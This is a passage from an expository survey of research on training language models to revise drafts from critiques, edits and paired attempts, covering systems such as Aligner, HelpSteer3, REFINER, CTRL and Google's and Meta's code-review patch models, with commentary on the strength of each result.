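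The corrector learned a general direction for revising answers. When a parent complained that their daughter had watched YouTube against the rules, Alpaca 7B, a small model from 2023, advised taking away her tablet. The corrector replaced this with sympathy for the parent's anger and a suggestion to talk with the daughter. Ji and colleagues also found a direction in the corrector's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) that controls how much it rewrites. By adding or subtracting this direction, they could move the corrector smoothly between copying an answer and changing most of it.

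The corrector did receive some feedback at test time, without further training. Instructions to prioritise empathy or helpfulness gave net win rates of 14% to 22% over the plain corrector, while an instruction to prioritise harmlessness made almost no difference. So the corrector could still follow instructions, but these were general enough to suit any draft, and following them is easier than acting on a comment about a particular sentence.

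### Stream Aligner

Aligner corrects only complete answers, and by then an early error may have spoiled the rest. *Stream Aligner* (Lou, Ji and colleagues, 2025) corrects each sentence as it is written. The generator writes one sentence, the corrector copies or rewrites it, and the generator continues from the corrected text. Each training example therefore contains a question, the answer so far, a next sentence and a better next sentence. GPT-4, Llama 3 70B and Qwen1.5 110B wrote the better sentences for about 22,500 prompts about helpfulness and safety and 3,504 maths problems from the three easiest levels of a competition set.

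A corrector with 8 billion parameters raised the maths accuracy of Llama 3 70B by 3.5 percentage points. One of the same size raised the accuracy of the much weaker Llama 3 8B by 11.3 points, and one with 2 billion parameters raised it by 6.1. In a separate comparison, ordinary fine-tuning of Llama 3 8B on answers to the same problems lowered its accuracy by 0.5 points, while Stream Aligner raised it by 5.8. This is decent evidence for the sentence-by-sentence format but weaker evidence for correction itself, because the corrector also adds what it learned from much larger models.

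For helpfulness and safety, the headline result is a net gain of 41.2% in helpfulness and 36.0% in harmlessness, with a 2-billion corrector behind Llama 2 70B. It depends heavily on the number of rounds of correction:

| Rounds | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | +76.1% | +9.7% |
| 4 | +73.4% | −23.1% |
| 6 | +51.0% | −12.0% |
| 7 | +41.2% | +36.0% |
| 10 | +9.9% | +22.2% |

The headline result comes from round 7, the best round for harmlessness. In round 6, the corrected answers lost more safety comparisons than they won. Lou and colleagues attribute these swings to an unstable evaluation method, so the results can't support a precise claim about any single round.

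### Later ways of making pairs

Later methods still train on a model's own good and bad attempts, but use them differently. *Leveraging Importance Sampling to Detach Alignment Modules from Large Language Models* (2025) also trains a small module to complement a large model. It criticises Aligner's reliance on a reference response as risky when inputs are unlike those in training.

Ding, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Self-Correction in Vision-Language Models via Rollout Augmentation*, applied pairing to reinforcement learning for a model with 8 billion parameters that answers questions about images. Useful corrections almost never occurred spontaneously. When the researchers appended "Wait" to a finished answer, the model turned a wrong answer into a right one in at most 0.3% of cases. They therefore created examples of correction by recombining the model's responses. The model writes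 eight responses to a question, each with a first answer, a marker and a second answer. Joining each first answer to each second answer gives 64 combinations. From these they select a balanced set of good and bad combinations, giving priority to those that go from wrong to right. Reinforcement learning can use the bad ones too, whereas Welleck's method only imitates good targets.

Average accuracy on seven benchmarks was 71.7% with selected combinations, 68.6% with random ones and 67.4% with none. As in the 2022 ablation, choosing the right pairs mattered more than having more of them. Standard reinforcement learning with sixteen new responses per question reached 70.7%, so selected combinations did one point better in 72% of the training time. The benchmarks score the final answer, which also improves if the model reasons better from the start, so the gains may not reflect better correction.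 None of the training used critiques from outside the model.

### What pairs can and cannot teach

Pairs without critiques teach a corrector which mistakes are common and what better outputs tend to look like. This can be very useful, but the corrector learns only one way to improve each kind of draft. For example, a parent who wants firm rules for tablet use has no way to ask for them.

Adding a critique to each pair does not necessarily solve this. With a critique c, supervised fine-tuning minimises

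loss = −log p(y′ | x, y, c)

where x is the problem, y the draft and y′ the target. The critique lowers the loss only if it helps to predict the target. Suppose the critique of the grooming program is "Divide the total by 60", but the target is the fresh solution, which the algorithm picked because it prints 20. The target never divides by 60. A corrector that did exactly as the critique asked would give this target a low probability, and training would push it away from obeying. The same happens when a critic complains about an essay's long introduction and the higher-rated version has an equally long introduction but better evidence. Over many such pairs, the corrector does best by ignoring the critique.

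One remedy is to write the critique based on the target, as Welleck and colleagues did for their sentences. Kapusuzoglu and colleagues instead had a large model criticise the student's draft and then use that critique to write a refined answer, which served as the target. To test whether the critique's content mattered, they trained three versions on the same roughly 10,000 drafts and targets, varying only the text of the critique.

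| Critique during training | MATH-500 | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| About this draft | 55.5% | 31.7% | 12.2% |
| About a different problem | 53.3% | 18.3% | 6.7% |
| One fixed generic sentence | 54.0% | 26.7% | 7.8% |

Training with critiques that did not match the target gave worse results than training with an empty phrase. The AIME difference between relevant and generic critiques is little more than one problem out of 30, but the order is the same on all three tests. These models saw no critique at test time, so the table does not show whether training with matching critiques produces a corrector that follows feedback.

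A critique also seems to carry information that a correct answer lacks. In *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search* (2026), a teacher model rates a student's reasoning piece by piece. The teacher reacted to the student's errors when it was shown a critique, but not when it was shown the reference solution. Removing the critique's quotes of the student's text made the teacher worse at locating errors, and removing the critique's reasons made it worse at correcting them. Given only a better output, a corrector still has to work out which part of the draft was wrong.

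A critique that matches its target perfectly may still teach the corrector little about using critiques if the corrector could have made the right repair without it. Suppose the corrector already gives that repair a probability of 0.9 from the problem and the draft alone. The loss is then 0.105 (using natural logarithms), so reading the critique can reduce it by at most 0.105. Now suppose the critique adds a third dog and the target prints 30. Without the critique, the corrector might give this target a probability of 0.001, for a loss of 6.9, so training pushes it hard to use the critique. The best pairs for teaching this would combine one draft with several different critiques, each with its own target. Sampling and scoring can't produce such pairs, because every output in the pool is an attempt at the original problem.

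## What do models learn from critiques and edits written by people?

Unlike sampling, people can supply a comment that asks for one particular change and an edit that makes it. These data are expensive because someone has to read the draft, work out what is wrong and rewrite it. The first researchers to train correctors on such data chose short, highly structured outputs, where a comment fits on one line and a program can check the repair.

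### Early correctors for database queries and everyday plans

*Speak to your Parser* (Elgohary, Hosseini and Awadallah, 2020) presents SPLASH, a dataset of 9,314 comments by crowdworkers on a model's faulty database queries. Each comment comes with the question, the faulty query and the correct one. In one example, a user wants the locations whose names contain the word "film", but the model's query returns their addresses. The comment is "Address is wrong. I want the name of the locations." The crowdworkers did not know SQL, the language of the queries, so a program described each query to them in simple steps.

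The best model trained on SPLASH corrected 25.2% of the faulty queries in the test set. The best method that ignored the comments corrected 11.9%, but it just took the original model's second choice, so this compares a trained corrector with no corrector at all. A more informative test paired each query with a comment about some other query. The trained model's accuracy fell to 5.6%, because it had learned to act on comments and the wrong ones misled it.

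Incomplete comments limit what a corrector can do. In a sample of 200 comments, 81.5% described the whole correction. The others covered only some of the errors or rephrased the question, mostly when the query was badly wrong. *Learning to Simulate Natural Language Feedback for Interactive Semantic Parsing* (2023) describes the same weakness in comments on queries that lacked a whole subquery (a query nested inside another) or contained a wrong one. For one such query, an annotator wrote only "don't repeat". The study left 652 of these examples out of its training data.

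In *NL-EDIT*, Elgohary, Meek and colleagues (2021) reached 41.2% on the SPLASH test set. Their model predicts a list of edits, such as "remove the maximum grade, add the average grade", instead of a new query, and a program applies the edits. They also generated 50,000 training examples automatically by damaging correct queries and writing comments that asked to reverse the damage. In these examples, the comment always matches the target. Predicting edits also means the model isn't rewarded for copying, because the list leaves out unchanged text. Even so, 16.9% of the queries had more errors after correction than before.

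Comments on queries usually name the change directly. For *Learning to Repair* (2021), Tandon, Madaan and colleagues asked crowdworkers for more general comments. The workers read plans that a model had written for everyday goals and explained each mistake as they would to a five-year-old. One plan for making cards includes picking up a pen twice, and the comment is "good plans shouldn't include redundant steps". The corrector has to work out which step to delete. Tandon and colleagues collected 1,542 examples and used 843 of them to train a model with 11 billion parameters.

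With the comment, this corrector predicted exactly the right edit 38% of the time. The same model trained without comments did so 3.5% of the time, and the trained corrector's accuracy fell to 3% when it received an irrelevant comment. The gap is so large partly because the plans contained about two mistakes each on average, and an edit counted only if it matched the one the crowdworker wanted. The draft didn't show which edit that was, so a model without the comment might fix the other mistake and get no credit.

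Exact matching also undercounts good edits. Tandon and colleagues examined 50 predictions marked as wrong and judged about half acceptable, which would put the true accuracy near 70%. Counting acceptable edits as correct would presumably also raise the 3.5% figure. In some of the real failures, the corrector misread the feedback. For example, when a plan repeated the step of walking to the locker room, a crowdworker wrote "you can't go where you already are", and the corrector swapped the two steps instead of deleting one. When several people had phrased the same point differently, the corrector made an identical edit about 60% of the time.

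Later work studied longer outputs. Wang and colleagues cite reports that models can revise well when the feedback is good, including Saunders and colleagues (2022) on summaries and Chen, Scheurer and colleagues (2023) on code. They knew of no such study for general requests to an assistant, which often have no correct answer to check against, and they intended HelpSteer3 to fill this gap.

### How Nvidia collected critiques and edits

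Wang and colleagues took requests from two collections of real chatbot conversations and had a range of open models write two responses to each. More than 7,000 annotators from over 80 countries took part. Three to five of them commented on each response in 2 to 10 sentences, starting with a verdict between "not helpful" and "perfectly helpful". Other people then edited the responses according to the comments. Using different people for the two jobs helps with training because when one person does both, the edit may reflect thoughts that aren't in the critique, and a model can't learn those from the critique.

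Editors received the comments of the three annotators whose ratings agreed most. They did not receive responses that most annotators had rated perfectly helpful, because these had nothing to fix. They also did not receive those that most had rated not helpful, because these needed a complete rewrite, much like the database queries that SPLASH's annotators could not handle.

The editing produced 14,461 pairs of original and edited responses. Editors summarised their changes but did not record which comments they had acted on. Wang and colleagues therefore used Llama 3.3 70B to compare each comment with the summary and removed comments that the summary did not address, leaving an average of 2.3 per response. This filter reduces the problem of edits that do not address the comments paired with them, but it is imprecise, since a comment with three complaints may pass when the editor dealt with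 only one. They also included each set of comments in every possible order in the training data so that the model would not learn to favour the first.

Some of the editors' changes are predictable without any critique. Edited coding responses were 782 characters longer on average, an increase of about 35%, probably because editors added explanations, code comments and handling of unusual cases. A corrector can learn to make such additions to every program.

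### Why the edit model copied, and how reinforcement learning stopped it

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of Llama 3.3 70B, one to write comments and one to edit. The edit model returned about 30% of responses unchanged, and they suspect the word-by-word training loss caused this.

A model can copy a whole draft even when it gives a high probability to some change. Suppose a draft has three paragraphs that an editor might cut, and the model gives each cut a probability of 40%, independently of the others. The probability of at least one cut is then 78% (1 − 0.6³). But keeping each paragraph is still more likely than cutting it, so a model that always writes the most likely next word will copy the whole draft. Wang and colleagues generated their edits this way, which is called greedy decoding. A model that could connect the critique to the right place in the text would give that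 cut a high probability, so frequent copying may be a sign that the model could not make this connection.

To stop the copying, the researchers first trained a reward model to score edits. Its training data cover 3,274 responses and pair a good edit with either an unchanged copy or an edit that did not follow the comments. The edits that did not follow the comments came from early in the project, when editors often followed their own opinions. When the researchers looked into these disagreements, they found that the commenters were right much more often than the editors, who had an incentive to avoid large changes because such changes take longer.

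In one pair, the request is "Tourism marriage" and the draft explains destination weddings in eight numbered points. A commenter objects that the point about "unique experiences" is generic and unnecessary. The good edit deletes only this point. The bad edit deletes both this point and the one about the local economy, adds a remark about local vendors' prices, and ends with new advice on marrying legally at home first. Many readers might prefer the bad edit because the legal advice is useful, and a reward model trained on general preferences could easily have chosen it. This reward model instead learns to score edits lower for unrequested changes.

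For each pair, training minimises

loss = −log σ(r_good − r_bad), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r_good and r_bad are the reward model's scores for the good and bad edits. If the scores are equal, the loss is 0.69. If the good edit scores 3 points higher, the loss is 0.05, so training raises the good edit's score relative to the bad edit's.

The edit model was then trained using this reward model's scores. It wrote four edits for each draft, and the algorithm compared each edit's score with the average of the other three. Suppose the four edits score 2, 1, 1 and −4, and the last one is a copy of the draft. The first edit is 2.67 points above the average of the others, so it becomes more likely. The copy is 5.33 points below, so it becomes less likely. During training the model sampled words according to their probabilities, so even a model that copies under greedy decoding would sometimes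 produce a real edit for comparison. The score also applies to the whole response, so the model gets no partial credit for copying most words correctly.

After at most 47 rounds of such training, the edit model no longer returned responses unchanged, but its benchmark scores hardly moved. On Arena Hard, a set of difficult requests, its score rose from 86.4 to 87.0, well within the margin of error. The new edits may often have been no better than the unchanged responses, or the benchmark may be too coarse to detect the improvement. The reward should also have taught the model to follow the critique, since half of the bad examples departed from it, but Wang and colleagues did not test this by changing the critique and comparing the edits.

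### Does the edit model need the feedback?

As a control, Wang and colleagues trained an edit model on the same drafts and edits with the comments removed. They could not add reinforcement learning to this version because their reward depends on how well an edit fits the comments. The fair comparison is therefore with the model trained with comments, before reinforcement learning.

They tested every version on responses from Llama 3.1 Nemotron 70B, a 2024 model, using three benchmarks that use versions of GPT-4 as judges. AlpacaEval contains 805 mostly simple requests, such as how US states got their names. MT Bench is of medium difficulty and is scored from 1 to 10. Arena Hard has 500 difficult requests, more than half of them about coding. The last column gives the 95% interval in brackets.

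| Version | AlpacaEval | MT Bench | Arena Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original responses | 57.6 | 8.98 | 85.0 (83.5–86.5) |
| Edit model trained without feedback | 67.4 | 9.14 | 84.5 (83.1–85.9) |
| Edit model with feedback | 64.4 | 9.12 | 86.4 (84.9–87.9) |
| The same after reinforcement learning | 62.8 | 9.16 | 87.0 (85.5–88.7) |
| Trained feedback model, untrained editor | 66.2 | 8.94 | 85.4 (83.8–86.8) |
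| Untrained model in both roles | 64.6 | 9.11 | 84.6 (83.1–85.8) |

On the easy requests in AlpacaEval, the edit model improved on the original responses by 9.8 points without feedback and 6.8 points with it. Most of the gain there seems to come from a general sense of how people improve a response. On Arena Hard, the model scored slightly below the original responses when it had no feedback and slightly above them when it did. Wang and colleagues conclude that feedback doesn't help with simple tasks but does with challenging ones, where improvements have to be more specific.

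This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. The two Arena Hard intervals overlap between 84.9 and 85.9, though overlap doesn't rule out a real difference. If the two results are treated as independent, the Arena Hard gap of 1.9 points is about 1.8 times its standard error, and the AlpacaEval gap of 3 points in the other direction is about 1.6 times its standard error. Researchers usually require a ratio of about 2 to call a difference significant. Both versions answered the same requests, so comparing them request by request might give a clearer result in either direction.

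The experiment also provides little evidence about critiques from people. The two models were trained on human comments, but at test time the feedback model wrote all the comments. It produced ten for each response, and the edit model received up to three. Many of them praised the response without suggesting a change, and Wang and colleagues estimate that the edit model had only about two useful comments to work with. A good editor given poor critiques would score about the same as an editor that ignores critiques. The benchmarks also score overall quality, and Don-Yehiya and colleagues found with user feedback that a judge of overall quality can easily overlook a specific fix.

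Training the editor appeared to help on difficult requests. With the same feedback model, the untrained editor scored 85.4 on Arena Hard and the fully trained one scored 87.0, although the intervals overlap. Instead of just editing the response, the untrained editor sometimes wrote out its planned changes, offered several alternatives, or replied to the feedback with "I'm glad to hear that the response was helpful".

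### More feedback or more attempts?

Because the feedback model wrote few useful comments, Wang and colleagues had it write up to 64 per response and kept those with the most words typical of criticism, such as "however" and "lack". Increasing the number of useful comments from about 2 to 16 raised the Arena Hard score from 87.0 to 89.0. But the score was almost as high, at 88.5, when the original model wrote 16 responses and a reward model picked the best, with no feedback or editing.

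Editing improved on retrying alone. The score rose to 90.2 when the system edited all 16 responses before picking one, and to 91.0 with eight responses and 16 useful comments on each. Wang and colleagues estimate that this last set-up generates about as much text as picking the best of 16 unedited responses, or about 16 times the text of a single response. That estimate seems to count only the drafts and edits. If the comments are as long as those in the training data, 64 of them come to about 28,000 characters per draft, while a draft has about 2,200. The retry control therefore generated much less text. Wang and colleagues also did not run these larger experiments with the edit model that never sees feedback, so the extra points could come from editing in general rather than from the feedback.

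The system's best score, 92.7, put it ahead of OpenAI's o1-preview (90.4) and DeepSeek R1 (92.3) in March 2025. Wang and colleagues reached this score by changing the model that picks the best response, so it isn't comparable with the 88.5 for plain retrying. They also asked people to compare the system's responses with the original model's. Of 44 valid comparisons, 16 favoured the system, 7 favoured the original model and 21 were about equal. If the two were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 16 to 7 would occur about 9% of the time.

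Larger feedback and edit models worked much better. On Arena Hard, the pair with 8 billion parameters each lowered the score of Llama 3.1 8B from 18.3 to 15.8, while the 70-billion pair raised it to 34.0 and raised Gemma 2 27B from 47.5 to 76.2. These gains may have little to do with feedback, because a strong editor can replace a weak answer with its own. Llama 3.3 70B is a better test because both models in the larger pair started as copies of it, and its score still rose from 62.4 to 74.8.

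A model can learn to make much of this improvement in its first draft. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on nearly 22,000 final responses from their system, without showing it any drafts or comments, and it scored 88.8 in a single pass. Part of the gain came from the stronger Nemotron model, which wrote the drafts behind those final responses. Still, a developer who only wants better answers may not need a corrector at test time.

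### Turning code reviewers' comments into patches

Software companies produce critiques and edits as part of their daily work. Before an engineer's change enters the shared code, a colleague reviews it and comments on particular lines. The engineer then edits the code or argues back. The company's records therefore contain a draft, a critique and usually a revision, all written by people who cared about the result.

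In *Resolving Code Review Comments with Machine Learning*, Frömmgen, Austin and colleagues at Google (2024) trained a model on 3 billion examples of programming work, about 60 million of them from code review. They inserted each reviewer's comment into the code at the line it referred to, and the model learned to predict the edit. For the final stage of training, they used only human-written comments on specific lines.

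Removing pairs in which the edit might not follow the comment, as Wang and colleagues did for HelpSteer3, improved the model's results. Authors at Google can answer a comment with a one-click "Done", which usually means that they made the change without discussion. Training only on comments with this answer increased the share of test comments that the model resolved correctly by more than 20%. Wang and colleagues did not measure the effect of their own filter, so the Google result is better evidence that such filtering helps.

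The system offers an edit only when the model is confident enough. The developers set the confidence threshold using past reviews, so that a chosen share of the edits above it match what the author wrote. They began with a target of 70% and lowered it to 50%, which did not make users less satisfied. Google Research's *Resolving code review comments with ML*, an earlier account from 2023, reports that the model could address 52% of comments at the 50% target. Frömmgen and colleagues give a recall of over 66% for a later version, but by their definitions recall cannot be higher than precision, so it is unclear what this number measures.

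Results from daily use are easier to interpret. In the first version, authors had to click to see an edit. In the second, reviewers saw the edit while typing their comment and could reject it, and the target dropped to 40%.

| Share of all reviewers' comments | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Model has a confident edit | 34.3% | 49.0% |
| Edit passes the reviewer | no such step | 33.1% |
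| Author previews the edit | 10.7% | 10.7% |
| Author applies the edit | 4.9% | 7.5% |

The 7.5% acceptance rate covers every comment that human reviewers wrote, including questions and objections that no edit could settle. Authors applied 46% of the edits they previewed in the first version and 70% in the second.

The second version also shows how an edit depends on the critique, because the model suggests edits while the reviewer is still typing. One reviewer wanted the code to check for a null pointer (a reference to nothing) before assigning a value. At first the model suggested renaming something or making unrelated assignments. Once the comment mentioned "check" and "null", it suggested the right edit, before the reviewer had specified which variable to check. The edit depended on the words, but the position of the comment supplied much of the information. Another reviewer had typed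 only "I believe the recommended way" when the intended edit appeared. Frömmgen and colleagues noticed that reviewers began to reword their comments to get the edit they wanted, which suggests that the wording affected the model's edits.

These are anecdotes, and Frömmgen and colleagues did not test the model with only the position of each comment and not its text. Such a test would show how many edits the model can predict just from which line somebody objected to.

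The model also sometimes responded to a comment without making the requested change. It added a "to do" note to make the change later, or deleted the code that the reviewer had commented on. Engineers sometimes do both, so the model may have learned this from them. The developers added filters to block such edits, along with edits more than five lines away from the comment.

### Meta's experiment with more training data

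Maddila, Ghorbani and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale*, compared three models on the same task at Meta. One was GPT-4o without further training. The other two were 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama, trained first on Meta's internal code and then on pairs of review comments and patches.

Engineers often address several comments in one patch, so annotators isolated the part of each patch that addressed the comment. They also checked that the comment was clear and that the patch made the requested change. The smaller training set has 2,900 pairs that passed these checks. For the larger one, paid annotators labelled 18,000 pairs over 14 weeks, and a small model trained on their judgements selected another 46,000 in less than a day. The model's judgements matched the annotators' on 79% of test pairs, so the larger set is noisier.

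For 206 test comments, the "exact match" column shows how often a patch produced exactly the file the engineer had written. The other two columns show how often authors applied the patches in real reviews.

| Model | Exact match | Applied, of comments that called for a change | Applied, of patches shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.2% | 10.5% | 21.3% |
| Llama, 2,900 pairs | 63.1% | 16.1% | 27.6% |
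| Llama, 64,000 pairs | 68.0% | 19.8% | 28.7% |

(The paper's introduction gives GPT-4o's acceptance rate as 13%, but its detailed results give 10.5% and 10.7% for two trials.)

Exact match is a strict test, since a patch fails if a single variable has a different name. Increasing the training data from 2,900 to 64,000 pairs yielded ten more matches among the 206 comments. The context window (the amount of text a model can read at once) also grew, so the additional pairs may not account for the whole gain.

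Authors saw a patch for about 50% of the relevant comments with GPT-4o, 59% with the smaller training set and 69% with the larger one (the second column of results divided by the third). They normally saw only patches that compiled and passed automatic checks and tests, so the larger training set seems to have helped mainly by leading the model to produce more working patches. Once authors saw a patch, they were hardly more likely to apply it, and the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.054).

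It is also unclear how much any of the training improved the models' ability to interpret comments. Maddila and colleagues compare the models on an example in which a reviewer asks for a check on whether a key exists in a dictionary. All three models do this, but GPT-4o uses an outdated function, the first Llama model uses the modern one that Meta prefers, and the second writes the same thing more concisely. Here the Llama models had learned how Meta's engineers write code. An engineer deciding whether to accept a patch would value this knowledge, but it would help just as much in writing code from scratch. Training a version of Llama on the same patches without the comments would have shown how much the comments contributed.

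Meta introduced the models one after another between October 2024 and March 2025, and gave each Llama model to all eligible engineers at once. So some of the increase in acceptance rates could also come from engineers getting used to the tool, or from different kinds of work in different months.

Google's 7.5% and Meta's 19.8% are not directly comparable, because Meta counts only comments that a classifier judged to require a code change. A fairer figure to compare with Meta's is the share of Google's confident edits that authors applied, about 15%. Maddila and colleagues make a similar comparison and conclude only that the two systems perform at a similarly high level.

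Meta did run randomised trials to test whether the patches slow down code review. In the first, reviewers saw the patch that GPT-4o had written in response to their comment. Changes spent 5.5% longer in review, and reviewers spent 6.7% more time looking at them. Engineers said they felt obliged to check the patch as well as the original code. Meta then collapsed the patches for reviewers and showed them in full only to the code's authors. In a second trial, Meta no longer detected a slowdown, and authors applied almost the same share of patches as before (10.5%, compared with 10.7%).

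Google instead gave reviewers a larger role. Reviewers know best what their comments meant, and they rejected about a third of the high-confidence edits in the second version of Google's system. Frömmgen and colleagues expect the tool to save authors hundreds of thousands of hours a year, but they do not report how much time reviewers spend checking the edits.

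## How are a critic and a corrector trained to work together on reasoning?

Code review produces critiques as a by-product, but few people comment on faulty steps in maths solutions, so reasoning researchers have mostly used a model as the critic. They can train the corrector to act on critiques, train the critic to write critiques that help a fixed corrector, or train both. When only the critic is trained, any improvement has to come from its critiques, whereas a trained corrector may have learned to use critiques or just to solve the problems.

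### Feedback on single steps

*REFINER* (Paul, Ismayilzada and colleagues, 2023) trained a corrector and a critic separately. In its main task, the corrector turns a short word problem into an equation. The critic's feedback follows a few templates, such as "The operator in #0 is incorrect", where #0 is the first operation. The feedback gives the type of error and often its position, but not the correction.

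A program introduced errors into correct equations by omitting, replacing or adding parts, then filled in the template that matched each change, so nobody had to write the critiques by hand. In another version, GPT-3.5 wrote the flawed equations. The critic, a model with 220 million parameters, learned to produce the feedback from the problem and the flawed equation.

Training the corrector took these steps:

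1. The model learns to write equations from 10% of the training data, so that its first attempts are not random.
2. It samples several equations for a problem, and the algorithm picks one.
3. An oracle critic, which always gives the right feedback, reports the errors in that equation.
4. The model reads the problem, its own equation and the feedback, and training makes the correct equation more probable.
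5. The process repeats for up to three rounds per problem.

The drafts are therefore the model's own, and the feedback always fits the target. The trained critic replaces the oracle only at test time. On SVAMP, a set of 1,000 word problems, the smaller of two correctors gave these results:

| Set-up | Correct equations |
|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 34.1% |
| Trained with feedback, no critic at test time | 39.8% |
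| Trained with feedback, trained critic at test time | 47.2% |
| Trained with feedback, oracle at test time | 66.0% |

Of the 13.1 points gained with the trained critic, 5.7 remain when there is no critic at test time, so training with feedback also made the model better at writing equations without it. The other 7.4 points depend on having the critic. The oracle's result is less impressive because the oracle had three rounds and the trained critic had one. There are only four basic operators, so a model told three times that its operator is wrong can find the right one by elimination.

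Paul and colleagues also replaced some of the training feedback with random feedback. When more than 75% was random, the corrector learned to ignore feedback, and the oracle helped no more than the ordinary critic. When less than 50% was random, there was no measurable harm. In a separate test, they trained a corrector on sound feedback and corrupted the feedback only at test time. The corrector did worse than with the trained critic when a quarter of the feedback was random, and its performance suffered seriously when more than half was. This is good evidence that the corrector's revisions depended on the content of the feedback, although it had only a few templates to learn.

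The abstract suggests that a person could replace the critic at test time, but the people in the experiments only rated outputs. In a task about moral norms, they judged 69% of the system's norms relevant, compared with 49% for a model of the same size fine-tuned without feedback.

### Correcting a whole solution or continuing from the error

Havrilla, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *GLoRe*, reduced the critique to the position of the first error. They trained versions of Llama 2 on maths word problems, using no data from people or stronger models. Their "global" corrections rewrite a solution from the beginning, while their "local" corrections keep everything before the marked error and continue from there.

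The training data for global corrections are pairs of wrong and right solutions to the same problem, as in the work of Welleck and colleagues. For local corrections, the algorithm first finds the error by having the model write eight continuations from each step of a solution. A step counts as sound if any of its continuations reaches the right answer. The first step from which none succeeds counts as the error, and the training target is a successful continuation from the step before it.

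The program about Jennifer's dachshunds shows the difference. Its first two lines correctly calculate 40 minutes a day and 1200 minutes in 30 days, so some continuations from there should reach the correct answer of 20 hours. The last line gives 1200 as the answer, which no continuation can repair. A local correction would keep the first two lines and add a division by 60, while a global correction could start again by counting groomings.

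A single corrector was trained on both datasets, with a marker in front of the faulty step or, for global corrections, at the start of the draft. At test time the right answer is unknown, so another model, trained on the step labels, predicts where the error is. The 13-billion-parameter version of this model labeled 81% of steps correctly on GSM8K, compared with 73% for a model trained only to predict whether a solution will end correctly. The second model's predictions are too pessimistic, because if the generator usually fails at division, the model may reject a sound first step just because the problem involves division.

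Global correction fixed 28.1% of this model's wrong drafts and local correction fixed 28.3%, so knowing the predicted position of the error gave almost no overall advantage. One reason is that the prediction is often wrong, and with the less accurate error finder, local correction fixed only 26.2%. Another is that a sound beginning can still lead the model into a calculation it cannot do. For example, if it has trouble dividing by a fraction, it may do better with a new approach that avoids the division.

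At least one of the two corrections was right for 41.2% of the wrong drafts. These figures imply that both corrections worked on 15.2% of the wrong drafts, more than half of the successes of each, although Havrilla and colleagues describe the two sets of solved problems as largely separate. Two attempts will also usually solve more problems than one, so a fairer control gave the generator three independent attempts and let a scoring model pick the best. Picking from the draft and its two corrections was about 8 points more accurate than this control on GSM8K, with a smaller advantage on the easier SVAMP problems. Correction therefore improved on resampling alone, but marking the error's position seems to have helped mainly by producing a different kind of second attempt.

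### Rewarding the critic for a better revision

A developer who can't retrain the corrector can still train the critic. *RL4F* (Akyürek et al., 2023) trained a critic with 770 million parameters to help GPT-3, a model more than 200 times larger that the researchers could use only through OpenAI's service. The critic first learned to imitate example critiques. Then, during reinforcement learning, it critiqued GPT-3's drafts, GPT-3 revised the drafts, and the critic earned a higher reward the more closely each revision matched a reference answer.

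The tests covered sorting words alphabetically, planning everyday tasks and summarising stories. The first column of results gives the share of lists sorted perfectly. The other two give ROUGE-1 scores, which measure word overlap with a reference text on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Feedback to GPT-3 | Sorted lists | Plans | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Improve the answer." | 65.9% | 15.8 | 54.3 |
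| Critic after imitation only | 38.9% | 19.4 | 53.2 |
| Critic after reinforcement learning | 66.1% | 22.1 | 55.1 |
| Reference critiques | 75.9% | 40.7 | 58.3 |

The fixed request to improve the answer serves as a control for the effect of retrying. On sorting, the trained critic beat this control by 0.2 points, or two lists out of 1,000. The critic achieved about a quarter of the additional gain from human critiques on plans, and about a fifth on summaries. GPT-3 could use good critiques, but the small critic rarely wrote them.

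GPT-3 sorted 63.7% of lists correctly before any revision, so comments from the critic trained only by imitation greatly reduced its accuracy. That critic had learned from artificial errors that didn't resemble GPT-3's own. Reinforcement learning was useful because it exposed the critic to GPT-3's real drafts and to the effects of its own comments.

Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, applied the idea to programs, where tests can score the revision. The generator and the critic both started as the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder, and only the critic was trained. Their method, CTRL, has two stages. In the first, Qwen2.5-Coder writes critiques with the help of test results, and the critic learns to produce these critiques without seeing the results. In the second, the critic writes several critiques of the same program, and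 the generator revises the program once for each. A critique scores 1 if its revision passes all the tests and 0 otherwise, and training favours critiques that score above the average for their program.

On CodeContests, a set of difficult competition problems, accuracy changed as follows. The critics saw no test results here.

| Critic | After one revision | After five |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder, untrained | 8.36% | 9.21% |
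| GPT-4o | 10.67% | 12.48% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, trained with CTRL | 11.76% | 16.24% |

The drafts scored 7.88% on a test set of only 165 problems, and the first revision using the trained critic's feedback solved about six more. Improvements were smaller on easier benchmarks, at 2.7 points on LiveCodeBench and 1.0 on MBPP+. The comparison includes self-criticism but doesn't test whether the model would improve by retrying without a critique.

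Much of the benefit of reinforcement learning came from doing less damage. After the first stage alone, accuracy was 8.36%, the same as with the untrained critic. The revisions fixed 3.8% of wrong programs but broke 38% of right ones. After the second stage, the fix rate was 5.1% and the break rate 11%. (The paper gives fixes and breaks as shares of all problems, and these rates follow from them.)

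### What is a critique worth?

Programs have tests, but most writing doesn't. Yu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, therefore score a critique by how often a judge model prefers the resulting revisions to the draft. They call their method RCO and this score critique utility:

critique utility = (revisions preferred to the draft + 0.5 × ties) / number of revisions

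Suppose the corrector writes five revisions of the grooming program for each of two critiques. The draft prints 1200, but the right answer is 20.

| Critique | Revisions | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| "The program never converts minutes to hours." | Four print 20, one is unchanged | (4 + 0.5) / 5 = 0.9 |
| "Check your arithmetic." | One prints 20, three are unchanged, one prints 1240 | (1 + 1.5) / 5 = 0.5 |

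The revision that prints 1240 changes the number of days to 31 but doesn't convert the units, so the judge prefers the draft. The unchanged copies count as ties, so a useless critique that always led to copies would have a utility of 0.5.

Training then changes the probability of each critique towards this ratio:

new probability / old probability = exp(utility / β) / average of exp(utility / β)

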